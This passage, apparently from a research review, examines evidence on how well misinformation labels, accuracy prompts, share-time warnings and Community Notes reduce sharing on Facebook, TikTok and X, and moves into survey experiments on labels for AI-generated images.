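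Effects measured on platforms are also smaller because some users miss the prompt and some posts are misclassified. Suppose people behave exactly as they said they would in surveys, and a prompt cuts sharing of false posts by 10% among those who read it. If only 60% of users see it, the average reduction is 6%. If half the posts that researchers count as misinformation are also accurate, and the prompt doesn't affect those, the measured reduction is 3%. These numbers are invented, but Lin and colleagues include missed ads and imprecise classification among their reasons for expecting smaller effects outside surveys. They add that users in the control group may see fewer false posts, and so share fewer, because people in the treatment group have stopped passing them on.

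The gap could also be larger than it appears, because people in the Twitter trial got prompts every day, while many survey participants got only one. In surveys that combined the usual headline-rating task with further prompts, Pennycook and Rand found a reduction of 16.5%, compared with 8.2% for the task alone. A fair survey benchmark for the Twitter campaign might therefore be higher than 10%.

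The trials show that a treatment that changes survey answers can also change real sharing in the same direction, by a few per cent. They don't isolate the gap between what people say and what they do, so any discount applied to survey effects also has to account for messages that users missed and posts that were misclassified. The effect of labels may shrink by a different amount than the effect of prompts when moving from surveys to real sharing, because users have to remember a prompt until they see a false post, whereas a label appears on the post itself.

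### Why answers and actions differ

Surveys force people to pay attention, which can by itself change their answers a great deal. In an experiment with 710 people, Pennycook and colleagues had one group judge each headline's accuracy immediately before saying whether they would share it. They estimate that this step, without any label, cut willingness to share false headlines by about half, more than Martel and Rand's labels did.

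Forced attention can bias a survey of labels in either direction. Participants notice labels they would have missed on a phone, which exaggerates the labels' effect. But close attention can also make the effect look smaller by making the control group more careful, as rating each headline's accuracy probably did in the test of Facebook's "Disputed" tag.

Surveys also show people an unusual mix of posts, often half of them false. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* varied the proportion of false posts from 12.5% to 50% and found that the interventions still worked when false posts were rare. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* mixed news with ordinary social posts and found that prompts still improved the quality of the news people shared. The artificial mix of posts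 is therefore unlikely to be the main reason survey results differ from results on platforms.

The lack of an audience in surveys could make labels look either stronger or weaker than they are in real sharing. In three surveys for *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth*, participants expected to gain more standing by sharing headlines that they considered accurate. If that is right, friends who can see the label give people an extra reason not to share, which surveys leave out. But participants also expected to gain standing from headlines that favoured their own party, so an audience also makes it more tempting to share falsehoods that favour that party.

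People who decide not to share a post on a real platform give up the likes and replies it might have brought, or the chance to annoy a political opponent. Survey participants lose nothing by saying they wouldn't share it, and they may not have considered what they would give up on a real platform, because nothing in the survey brings it to mind.

Some participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. The purpose of an accuracy prompt can be disguised. Pennycook and colleagues presented the headline-rating task as a pretest for another study, and participants who did it were no more likely than others to say afterwards that sharing accurate content was important. If they had been trying to please the researchers, that answer should have changed as well. The purpose of a red stamp reading "FALSE" followed by a question about sharing is much harder to disguise, which is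 a reason to expect surveys to inflate the effects of labels more than those of prompts.

Habit might widen the gap further. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* that likes and comments train people to share automatically whenever the platform presents the usual cues. In their second study, 839 people decided whether to share 16 headlines using a simulated Facebook button and answered questions about how automatically they share news. The 15% with the strongest habits accounted for 39% of the false headlines shared. Participants with strong habits shared 42% of true headlines and 26% of false ones, while those with weak habits shared 13% and 3%.

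*Report #12* (2025), from Transparent Replications, a project that re-examines published studies, lists many problems with the second study, so these numbers should be read with caution. One of the four habit questions mistakenly asked about reading news instead of sharing it. Most of the percentages are predictions from a statistical model, and the model's "weak habit" group has a score below the lowest possible. The data also do not support Ceylan and colleagues' claim that thinking about accuracy does not deter habitual sharers. Rating accuracy first improved discernment on average, and there was no good evidence that it helped habitual sharers any less. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious many of these problems are.

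Even if the results are right, participants clicked a simulated button, so the study cannot show that habit makes survey answers differ from real shares. The idea is still plausible, because if cues on the platform trigger the habit, a questionnaire without those cues should trigger it less. People may then respond to a label in a survey that they would ignore when sharing on Facebook. A few such people could matter a great deal, since few users share misinformation at all. In the Facebook trial, 93.5% of users had shared none in the week before it began, even though the researchers had deliberately included extra users who often did.

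### Evidence from health behaviour

Psychologists have studied the gap between intentions and behaviour for decades, mostly in areas other than online sharing. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much.

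*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), a review of this literature, reports later estimates of that proportion for health behaviour, ranging from about a third to nearly two thirds. Eleven experiments on physical activity changed intentions by 0.45 SD and behaviour by 0.15 SD, while 25 on physical activity or healthy eating changed them by 0.64 and 0.41 SD.

Some of the change in behaviour may also have had nothing to do with intentions. Conner and Norman note that Webb and Sheeran examined 15 further experiments in which intentions changed by only 0.07 SD, yet behaviour still changed by 0.20 SD. Compared with these, the experiments that did shift intentions changed them by an extra 0.59 SD and behaviour by an extra 0.16 SD, about a quarter as much. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, but it shows how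 much the estimate depends on the method.

Health behaviour is an imperfect guide to sharing. Taking up exercise requires effort over weeks or months, during which people's intentions may weaken. Declining to share a post takes no effort, and people decide seconds after seeing the label. Both differences suggest that intentions about sharing should be easier to carry out. But Conner and Norman report that interventions are less effective at reducing a behaviour than at increasing one, and that changing attitudes has less effect on things people do often, such as eating, than on occasional ones, such as cancer screening. Labels are meant to reduce sharing, and the people who matter most share posts often.

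The health experiments also followed up the people whose intentions they had changed. Research on labels usually compares survey participants who had to look at a label with platform users who may never have noticed it. The health literature gives good reason to expect labels to have smaller effects on real sharing than on survey answers, but it can't be used to estimate how much smaller.

### Ranking interventions

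Researchers who rely on surveys can accept that surveys overstate effects and still argue that they show which interventions work best. If real effects are always about a third of survey effects, the intervention with the largest effect in a survey will also have the largest effect on the platform. The health literature offers some support. Across Webb and Sheeran's experiments, treatments that produced larger changes in intention also tended to produce larger changes in behaviour (a correlation of 0.57).

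Accuracy prompts provide a weaker test. Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of prompt in surveys about COVID-19 headlines, and Lin and colleagues cite their work as evidence that different kinds are similarly effective. The Facebook trial also found no significant difference between its three versions. Its estimated reductions were 1.0% for an image with tips on critical thinking and 3.4% for each of the other two, but it was too imprecise to determine whether that difference was due to chance. Finding no clear difference between prompts in either setting is not much evidence that surveys can identify the most effective one.

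The argument also depends on every intervention losing about the same proportion of its effect outside the survey. A small label with persuasive wording might reduce sharing by 12% when people read it, and a larger, blunter one by 8%. The small label would do better in a survey where everyone reads both. But if 20% of users notice the small label on a phone and 50% notice the large one, the reductions become 2.4% and 4%, and the ranking reverses. Surveys are therefore more useful for choosing between two wordings of the same banner than between a banner and a pop-up that people have to dismiss.

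## Warnings shown when a user presses share

People can scroll past a banner, but a share-time warning makes them choose to cancel or continue before the post is shared. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok show both a banner on the post and a pop-up when someone presses share.

On Facebook and Instagram, the pop-up shows fact-checkers' articles about the post, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. On TikTok, the banner reads "Caution: Video flagged for unverified content" and the pop-up reads "Are you sure you want to share this video?" *Social Media Content Labeling Archive* (Polny and Wihbey, 2021) describes a red "cancel" button and a transparent "share anyway" button. The cancel button is more prominent, so some people probably cancel without much thought.

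TikTok's notice is closer to a harm label and is not a fact-check label in the sense used here. It marks videos as unverified when fact-checkers could not confirm or refute them, often during breaking news, and some of those videos will turn out to be accurate. If fact-checkers find a video false, TikTok's policy is to remove it.

### Reported cancel rates

Platforms that have signed the EU's code on disinformation report on their work every six months. Some have included a share cancel rate, the percentage of people who press share, see the warning and do not complete the share.

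| Platform | Period | Label on the post | EU cancel rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | July–December 2023 | Fact-check label | 47% |
| Facebook | July–December 2024 | Fact-check label | 47% |
| Instagram | July–December 2023 | Fact-check label | 38% |
| Instagram | July–December 2024 | Fact-check label | 46% |
| TikTok | July–December 2025 | Unverified label | 31.26% |

The TikTok figure comes from TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026). Cancel rates ranged from 25.89% in Croatia to 36.23% in Spain. TikTok labelled only 9,115 videos posted in the EU in those six months, nearly half of them in France and Germany. TikTok counts videos by where they were posted and cancellations by where the user was, so Malta has a cancel rate of 28.83% despite having no labelled videos. The table does not show how many people saw the pop-up, so some of the differences between countries may be due to chance.

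Meta's 2023 figures are in its *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report, and its 2024 figures are in *Report March 2025* (2025). Instagram's rate rose eight points in a year, while Facebook's stayed the same. The summary with the 2024 figures does not explain the rise. Meta may have changed the pop-up, or fact-checkers may have rated a different mix of posts.

The 2023 country figures suggest that cancel rates are a poor measure of how careful people are. In Sweden, the rate was 56% on Facebook and 35% on Instagram, while in the Czech Republic it was 35% and 37%. National attitudes to misinformation can't explain Sweden's gap between the two apps. Meta's rates are even harder to compare with TikTok's, because Meta counts attempts to reshare, TikTok counts users, and the two companies' labels mean different things.

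Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, updated in June 2026, no longer gives cancel rates. Measure 21.1 has "N/A" where they used to appear, the table below it lists the EU countries with no numbers, and the executive summary doesn't mention them either. The same report describes the fact-checking programme in Europe as still running, so the missing figures don't mean that Meta has dropped the warning there.

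### Why a cancel rate is not a treatment effect

Meta's 2023 report gives the cancel rates under the heading "actions proving effectiveness of measures and policies". But the 47% rate for fact-checked posts on Facebook has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many shares the warning prevented. Some people who press share would have given up even without a warning. They may have pressed the button by accident, failed to find the friend they wanted, or changed their minds while writing a comment.

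Suppose a fraction *a* of people who press share would abandon the share anyway, and a fraction *c* abandon it when they see the warning. If the same number of people press share either way, the warning reduces completed shares by

(*c* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

If 47% of users cancel after seeing the warning, it reduces sharing by 41% if 10% would have abandoned the share anyway, by 24% if 30% would have, and not at all if 47% would have. Meta can't estimate *a*, the proportion who would have abandoned the share anyway, from the cancel rate alone, but it could do so by withholding the pop-up from a random sample of users.

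The cancel rate can also be too low as a measure of the whole label's effect, because it leaves out people who saw the notice on the post and never pressed share. Imagine 1,000 people watching a TikTok video, with a cancel rate of 31% once the label is on:

- Without a label, 100 people press share and 90 complete it. With the label, the banner puts off 20 of them, so 80 press share and about 55 complete it. Shares fall by 39%.
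- Without a label, 100 people press share and 75 complete it. With the label, 100 still press share and 69 complete it. Shares fall by 8%.

The same cancel rate is compatible with both.

A better banner could even lower the cancel rate. If TikTok made the banner in the second case clearer, perhaps only 60 people would press share. Those 60 would be the most determined, so perhaps only 20% of them would cancel, leaving 48 shares instead of 69. A company that judged the label by its cancel rate would wrongly conclude that it had become less effective.

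Some people who cancel also share the video another way, such as by sending a screen recording. A cancel rate would count them as successes.

### TikTok's test

TikTok compared labelled videos with a control group before it introduced the warning, in a test it designed with Irrational Labs, a behavioural science company. Hernandez (2021), a product manager at TikTok, announced the results on 3 February 2021 in *New prompts to help people consider before they share*. Viewers shared videos 24% less often with the banner and pop-up, and likes on the videos fell by 7%.

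The 24% figure compares sharing with and without the label, so unlike the 31.26% cancel rate, it accounts for people who would have abandoned the share anyway. It also includes people whom the banner put off before they pressed share. It is therefore the better guide to the label's effect, although it is older and the pop-up or its users may have changed since.

The test is hard to assess because TikTok published little about it. The announcement gives no sample size, confidence interval or starting rate of sharing. Irrational Labs' *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* confirms the test had a control group and calls it an experiment, which suggests random assignment. It does not describe how users or videos were assigned, but offers a longer report with "as much information as we are legally allowed to" share. Both companies also had an interest in a good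 result.

Even with those doubts, 24% is large for a change in real sharing. Among Facebook users who had recently shared misinformation, the accuracy prompts that Lin and colleagues tested reduced the number who shared any more by 2.6%. But the TikTok figure applies only to labelled videos, while the Facebook figure covers every post that Meta's measures flagged as misinformation. If labelled videos accounted for 5% of all shares of misleading videos on TikTok, a 24% reduction in their shares would lower the total by 1.2%.

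The result is also close to the 24.7% reduction in sharing intention that Martel and Rand found in surveys. This is probably a coincidence, because their labels gave a verdict without a pop-up, while TikTok's used a pop-up and gave no verdict.

### Friction or information

A pop-up informs people, but it also makes sharing take slightly more effort, which designers call friction. Kristen Berman, the founder of Irrational Labs, told Gizmodo that misinformation often puts people in an emotional "hot state" in which they act on impulse, and that a pause lets them reconsider. Berman presented this as a hypothesis, and the test could not confirm it because TikTok tested the banner and the pop-up together.

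The 7% fall in likes probably came from the banner, because the pop-up doesn't appear when someone presses like. If the banner reduced sharing by about the same amount, the pop-up would account for most of the 24% fall in sharing. However, people may be more careful about sharing a doubtful video than about liking it, in which case the banner caused more of that fall.

WhatsApp's limits on how many chats a user can forward a message to at once show that obstacles can reduce sharing without any information about accuracy. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, reports in its 2025 figures that tighter limits in April 2020 immediately reduced virality by 70%, and that a 2022 limit on forwarding to groups reduced forwarded messages to groups by about 20%. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, and a cap on forwarding is a much bigger obstacle than one extra tap. The limits also apply to accurate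 messages, so they may not improve sharing discernment.

A pop-up shown when a user presses share might reduce sharing by informing people or simply by being a nuisance. If it informs them, it should reduce shares of false posts more than shares of true ones, whereas a nuisance should reduce both about equally. In that second case, a platform could get the same result by making its share button harder to find. A test could show some users the usual warning and others a neutral pop-up that only asks them to confirm the share. Any difference in sharing between the groups would come from the warning's content.

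The effect of warning labels is easily confused with the effect of added friction, as Twitter's experience in 2020 shows. The company credited its labels with a 29% fall in quote tweets of misleading information. But Gizmodo points out that Twitter was also adding friction to retweets across the whole site at the time, a change it reversed after about two months.

### Labels and reduced distribution

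Demotion can make a label look far more effective than it is. Meta demotes posts rated "False", "Altered" or "Partly False", and TikTok keeps videos with the unverified label out of the For You feed, its main page of recommended videos.

Suppose 100,000 people would normally see a post and 1% would share it, giving 1,000 shares. Demotion cuts the audience by 80%, and the label cuts the rate of sharing by 24%. (The 80% is invented.) The results would be:

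| | Viewers | Rate of sharing | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Label only | 100,000 | 0.76% | 760 |
| Demotion only | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Both | 20,000 | 0.76% | 152 |

Shares fall by 85% when Meta both labels and demotes a post, but adding the label to a post it has already demoted prevents only 48 more shares. Crediting the label with the whole fall would greatly overstate its effect. In its own summary, Meta reports the two measures together, saying that it used fact-checks in the second half of 2024 to "both label and reduce the virality of" more than 27 million items on Facebook in the EU.

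Meta sometimes demotes posts while they wait for a fact-check, so comparing a post's shares before and after it gets a label does not isolate the label's effect. In March 2025 a Facebook user posted footage of a Serbian protest, with added chanting, as if it showed supporters of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in the Netherlands. Meta's software flagged the post, and the company temporarily lowered it in the feeds of users outside the United States. Fact-checkers never reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*. If they had rated it false, the period before the label would already have included some demotion.

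A label can also affect shares by changing what posters do. TikTok tells creators when it flags their videos, and Meta notifies people who shared a post that fact-checkers later rate, so some may delete the post. Meta also reduces the reach of pages and accounts that repeatedly share false content, so a page owner who sees the pop-up may cancel the share to avoid a penalty rather than because the fact-check convinced them.

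This problem affects cancel rates and TikTok's test less than it affects total shares, because the first two are proportions. A smaller audience does not by itself change the percentage who share, but it may include a different mix of people. Those who find a video that TikTok doesn't recommend may follow its creator or have searched for it, and they could be harder to deter than the average viewer.

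Posts rated "Missing Context" would allow a cleaner comparison, because Meta generally labels them without demoting them. Meta also shows the pop-up when people try to share rated posts. If it withheld the label and pop-up from a random group of users, the difference in sharing would be a fair estimate of their combined effect. Meta's published cancel rates combine all the ratings.

### Pop-ups for AI labels

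Neither Meta nor TikTok clearly describes a warning that appears when users share a video or post labelled only as AI-generated. TikTok counted 32.5 million EU videos with its AI label in the second half of 2025, about 3,600 for every video with its unverified label, but it reports how often users cancel a share only for the unverified label.

The closest example of a share warning for an AI label is Meta's pop-up on posts labelled "High Risk AI", but that label concerns the risk of harm. According to the Oversight Board, the pop-up's wording depends on whether the content was made with AI. The Board groups the ordinary "AI Info" label with the High Risk labels as labels for manipulated media, so its description could mean that "AI Info" also triggers the pop-up. Meta's published figures on "AI Info" do not mention a pop-up. The Board has asked Meta to explain publicly how the labels differ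 and what each one triggers.

The High Risk labels would be good for testing a share-time warning, because Meta does not demote posts that carry them. Meta has not published a cancel rate for them, and its staff apply them so rarely that a test might take a long time to gather enough posts.

Showing the pop-up on every AI-labelled post would give researchers plenty of data, but it would also interrupt people sharing AI art and harmless jokes. Users who saw it several times a day might soon start pressing "share anyway" without reading the warning, even on the few posts where it mattered.

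## Community Notes and reposts on X

Meta and TikTok have published too little for outsiders to measure how their warnings affect sharing, but X (formerly Twitter) releases its data on every Community Note. Several research teams have combined this data with running counts of reposts, so they measure actual sharing rather than intentions. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) report in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* that X does not automatically reduce the visibility of a post that gets a note, so demotion does not distort the results as it does on Facebook.

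### How a note gets onto a post

Volunteer contributors write the notes, usually with a link to a source, and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and scores each note by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. During the periods studied, X publicly displayed notes that scored about 0.40 or more, and only contributors could see the rest.

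Someone has to notice the post and write the note, which then needs about ten ratings in practice, and each step takes time (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). The algorithm pulls every score towards zero, and a note with few ratings cannot overcome that pull, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. A note on an obscure post may therefore never appear. An accurate note may also never appear if the claim divides raters by party.

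In Renault and colleagues' data, only 11.3% of notes were rated helpful, and these took a median of 14.3 hours to appear after the post. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found a median of 18.1 hours. In both datasets, posts got half their reposts within about six hours.

### Building a comparison without random assignment

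Like fact-check labels, notes tend to appear on popular posts, so comparing total reposts for posts with and without notes could hide the notes' effect. In Chuai and colleagues' 2024 data, noted posts had a median of 432 reposts, compared with 258 for posts whose proposed notes X never displayed. Comparing a post's reposts before and after the note would exaggerate the effect, because people repost less as a post ages.

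Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, dealt with both problems by building a "synthetic control" for each noted post. They tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, they combined posts from the other 33,321 into a weighted blend whose reposts, likes, replies and views had followed nearly the same path before the note appeared. They used the blend's later reposts to estimate how many the noted post would have received without the note.

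Suppose a post has 600 reposts when its note appears. The computer picks three posts without notes, which had 500, 700 and 700 reposts at the same age, and weights them 50%, 30% and 20%. The blend also has 600. Two days later the three posts have 800, 1,000 and 1,100 reposts, so the blend has 920, while the noted post has only 770. The note has prevented an estimated 150 reposts. That is 47% of the 320 the post would have gained after the note, but only 16% of its total. (These numbers are invented, and the real method matches the whole path of several measures, not one count.)

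The other two teams used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in reposts among noted posts with the change among similar posts over the same hours. Renault and colleagues chose posts whose notes scored just above or just below the threshold for display, so that the notes had similar ratings. Chuai and colleagues paired each noted post with one that had a similar author and content but no displayed note.

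### The fall in reposts after a note

| Study | Noted posts | Compared with | Reposts after the note | Total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | 6,757 | Blends of posts with the same history | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Renault and colleagues | 575 | 711 posts just below the threshold | −49.1% | About −16% |
| Chuai and colleagues (2024) | About 20,500 | One similar post each | −62.0% | −15.3% |

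The first column of percentages covers different periods: 48 hours after the note for Slaughter and colleagues, up to 24 hours for Renault and colleagues, and hours 1 to 12 for Chuai and colleagues. Chuai and colleagues also studied a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024, and found that notes became more effective, with the reduction rising from about 25% in each of the first two months to 70.5% by the end. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues also covered, Chuai and colleagues estimated reductions of 46% to 55%, close to Slaughter and colleagues' estimates.

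Renault and colleagues checked their result with a second method. They matched 1,700 noted posts to others with almost identical reposts up to the time of the note, regardless of topic or author. The noted posts went on to get 594 reposts on average, 52.4% fewer than the expected 1,250.

These reductions are much larger than the few per cent that accuracy prompts achieved on Facebook and Twitter, and at least as large as the effects of fact-check labels in surveys. The comparison with surveys is loose, because a note gives a reason and a source, which most labels in the survey experiments did not, and because repost counts include knock-on effects. When one person decides not to repost, their followers may never see the post and so can't repost it. This probably helps explain why the reduction in the 2024 study grew from 38.6% in the first hour after the note to 68.2% in the twelfth.

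During the pilot phase, X also ran a randomised test in which users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Slaughter and colleagues cite this result as evidence about individual decisions. The estimate should be lower than the other figures if knock-on effects matter, although notes may also have been less effective during the pilot. Renault and colleagues advise caution because X ran the test internally and did not release the data.

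### What could bias the estimates

The main worry about the comparison posts is that people might have kept reposting them for longer regardless of notes. Their notes fell short of the threshold for display, and some of the posts may have been accurate, while others may have been so divisive that raters could not agree. Slaughter and colleagues tested this by using only comparison posts whose notes had come fairly close to the threshold. The estimated effect changed little, from 259 fewer reposts per post to between 254 and 262. When they also matched posts on their text, the estimate was 248 or 249. They also pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour, as expected if the method works.

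The estimated drop in views is less certain. It nearly doubled, from about 160,000 views per post to 300,000, under the strictest limit on comparison posts. The matches also got worse as the pool shrank, so it isn't clear which figure is more accurate.

Events outside X are harder to rule out. If a newspaper debunks a claim, raters may quickly agree on a note that links to the article, while other users stop reposting the claim because they have read the article too. The estimated effect of the note would then include the whole fall in reposts. Matching on earlier reposts cannot remove this bias, because the two posts' repost counts start to differ only when the article comes out. X's randomised test avoids this problem and still found a substantial effect, so outside news is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

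Deleted posts could bias the results the other way. Slaughter and colleagues needed 48 hours of data after each note, so their analysis excludes posts that users deleted soon after the note appeared. If notes prompt deletions, the true effect on reposts is larger than the estimate.

### Why total spread changes much less

In Slaughter and colleagues' study, posts with notes averaged 1,975 reposts, compared with an estimated 2,234 if they had not received notes. About three quarters of those 2,234 reposts had already happened when the note appeared, so although notes cut later reposts nearly in half, they reduced the total by only 11.6%.

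The effect depends heavily on how soon the note arrives:

| Time from post to note | Reposts after the note | Total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Late notes have fewer reposts left to prevent, and they prevent a smaller share of them. Posts that get quick notes may differ in other ways from posts that get slow ones, so speeding up a slow note might not give it the full effect of a fast one. Chuai and colleagues simulated showing every note two hours after the post and estimated a 53.1% reduction in total reposts, but this assumes that notes would work as well two hours after a post as they do later.

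The 15.3% in the 2024 study is an average of each post's percentage reduction, so a post with 50 reposts counts as much as one with 50,000. The average number of reposts was 1,793, which is 20% below the predicted 2,239. The 20% figure is the better guide to how many reposts notes prevented. It is higher because the reductions were larger on more popular posts, and Renault and colleagues report that notes appear sooner on posts with high visibility.

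Views fell less than reposts, probably because followers and X's recommendations still bring people to a post. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes cut views after the note appears by 13.5% and total views by 5.5%, from 2.89 million to 2.73 million per post. Views after the note are less worrying than earlier ones because the correction appears with the post. But Slaughter and colleagues point out that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to believe it later, even if they doubted it at first.

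Notes also shortened the chains of reposts from one person to the next, relative to comparison posts that had grown by the same amount. Notes may therefore have less influence on an author's own followers, who see the post directly and may share the author's views, than on people further along the chain.

Some notes may draw attention to the post. Posts that received a note more than 47 hours after publication then gained 13.6% more views than their synthetic controls. Reposts appeared to increase after the note on a third of all noted posts, but estimates for single posts are noisy, and many of those increases are probably due to chance.

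An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), found no clear effect on total reposts. It analysed 30,267 posts from before and after X made notes visible to all American users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. The data included each post's final repost count but not when the reposts happened. After the American launch, misleading posts with helpful notes got 35.5% fewer reposts than expected, based on misleading posts without such notes. But posts that contributors had marked as not misleading showed a similar fall of 39.5%, even though X displayed no notes on them, so something other than the notes probably caused both falls.

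The same team compared posts just above and below the display threshold and found no significant difference in total reposts. For posts after the worldwide launch, the 95% interval calculated from their published estimates runs from 14% fewer reposts to 46% more. In a larger sample that includes the American launch, the interval is 8% fewer to 48% more. Data this noisy could easily miss a 12% effect on total reposts, especially in the early months, when notes seem to have been least effective. Renault and colleagues add that a study without timelines cannot show how a post's spread changes when its note appears. The null result is therefore good evidence that notes did not drastically change total spread, but it only weakly supports the claim that they had no effect.

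### Deletion by authors

Notes also lead some users to delete their posts. Renault and colleagues found that users had deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes scored just above the threshold and 8.6% of those just below. Chuai and colleagues' 2024 study estimates that a note raises the odds of deletion by 103.4%. The two results agree closely, because an increase of that size in the odds would raise a deletion rate of 8.6% to about 16%.

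Deleting a post stops it from spreading further unless others have copied it, but neither team could see when authors deleted their posts. Deleting a post an hour after it goes up might prevent most of the spread, while deleting it a week later might prevent almost none.

People whose posts receive a note don't seem to become more careful afterwards. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after X displayed a note on one of their posts, or before and after an equivalent date if X never displayed the note. After a first note, the number of original posts changed by −0.1%, with an interval from −2.7% to +2.6%. The number of posts that an AI model classified as misleading did not change significantly either.

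The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand published 10.2% more posts after the note. Weaker evidence suggests that they also published 8.3% more misleading posts. The first result held up when the team corrected for testing many characteristics, but it comes from a subgroup and needs replication. If it is right, estimates based on single posts overstate how much notes reduce misinformation, because some accounts offset part of the reduction by posting more.

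### AI-written notes and Meta's version

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own staff run AI systems that propose notes. People still rate the notes, and their ratings determine which ones X displays. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in about a year. In June 2026, one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of all displayed notes. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI writers. Much of the AI output therefore probably adds to coverage and doesn't just replace human work.

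AI writers should also reduce delay. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But posts reach it mainly through user requests and other signs of doubt. The median post is about three hours old in its widest feed and about nine or ten hours old in the narrower feeds, which supply most of its notes. The note then has to collect ratings, so many AI-written notes probably still appear after most reposts have happened.

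Li and Bakker's trial shows how much timing can matter. From November 2025 to January 2026, their own AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI's notes on average, but X displayed only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. Where a post had both, the human note usually came first and collected more ratings.

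Neither study measured reposts, so the effects found in 2022–2024 may not apply to today's notes. More and faster notes should prevent more reposts in total. But if AI writers add notes to posts that few people are sharing, the average effect per note could fall.

There is even less evidence for other platforms. All of these studies of reposts concern X, although Meta has notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok and YouTube are testing their own. Notes on Facebook could have a different effect even with the same wording, because the effect depends on how quickly Meta's raters agree and how much of a post's spread comes from resharing.

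### Notes on AI-generated images and video

A note under the fake picture of Trump's arrest might state that the picture is AI-generated and that the arrest never happened, combining an AI-origin label with a correction. Because X records reposts, notes like this are one of the closest available tests of whether the effects of fact-check labels carry over to AI-generated material.

The results so far are encouraging but indirect. Slaughter and colleagues found some of the largest effects on posts where contributors had ticked "altered media" as a reason the post was misleading. Notes also cut later reposts by 50.7% on posts with a single image, compared with 37.9% on text-only posts. Chuai and colleagues' 2024 study found a similar gap, with reductions of 64.4% for posts with media and 53.9% for those without.

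However, "altered media" includes ordinary photo editing, and the data come from early 2023, when AI-generated video was still rare. Posts with altered media may also have been more popular or received their notes sooner, and both are associated with larger effects. Slaughter and colleagues warn against treating these differences as causal.

Later studies identify AI-generated posts directly but don't measure how reposts change after a note. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) used an AI model to read the notes on 82,076 posts and classified 7.3% of them as AI-generated. These posts were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, though a model rated them less believable. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) also found AI-generated material over-represented among the most popular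 1% of posts, by a factor of 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos. This comparison between kinds of post doesn't show that notes fail to reduce reposts of AI-generated material.

Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median time to a first proposed note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for real videos with misleading captions. But raters agreed on at least one note for 36% of the AI-generated videos, compared with 30% of the miscaptioned ones. AI-generated videos may therefore be more likely to get a note, and to get it after more people have shared them.

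Users' reactions are also hard to predict. Drolsbach and colleagues found that misleading AI-generated posts are more often about entertainment, and people who share a picture for fun may not mind that it is fake. But Slaughter and colleagues found that notes had large effects on misleading satire too, so many people who share such posts may not realize they are satire.

Researchers could test this directly by building synthetic controls for AI-generated posts alone, then comparing notes that only identify the material as AI-generated with notes that also correct the claim. The wording varies enough to try this, because about 40% of the notes on AI-generated images in Chrysidis and colleagues' data don't explicitly mention AI. If reposts fell as much after notes that only state the origin as after notes that also correct the claim, AI-origin labels would look more promising as a way to limit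 misleading posts. The test would still leave out AI art and other harmless material, because X displays notes only on posts that contributors consider misleading.

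## Labels on AI-generated images

To find out whether an AI-origin label deters sharing without a correction, researchers have to show similar people the same picture with different labels. Wittenberg and colleagues did this in two survey experiments, with 3,223 Americans in October 2023 and another 4,356 that December.

### The labels and the questions

Each person saw one post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be AI-generated and misleading. The first experiment used 14 images, and the second added 15 more. The images included the picture of Trump's arrest and one that seemed to show Joe Biden converting to Buddhism. A control group saw the post without a label, and everyone else saw it with a label in a small banner below the image.

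The first experiment tested four banners:

| Label | What it called the content |
|---|---|
| AI-Generated | "media that was generated using artificial intelligence" |
| Artificial | "artificial content that has been edited or digitally altered" |
| Manipulated | "media that was altered, manipulated, or fabricated" |
| False | "media that has been reviewed by independent fact-checkers" |

The first is an AI-origin label and the last is a fact-check label. The other two, "manipulated" and "fabricated", describe how someone made the content but also suggest an intent to deceive.

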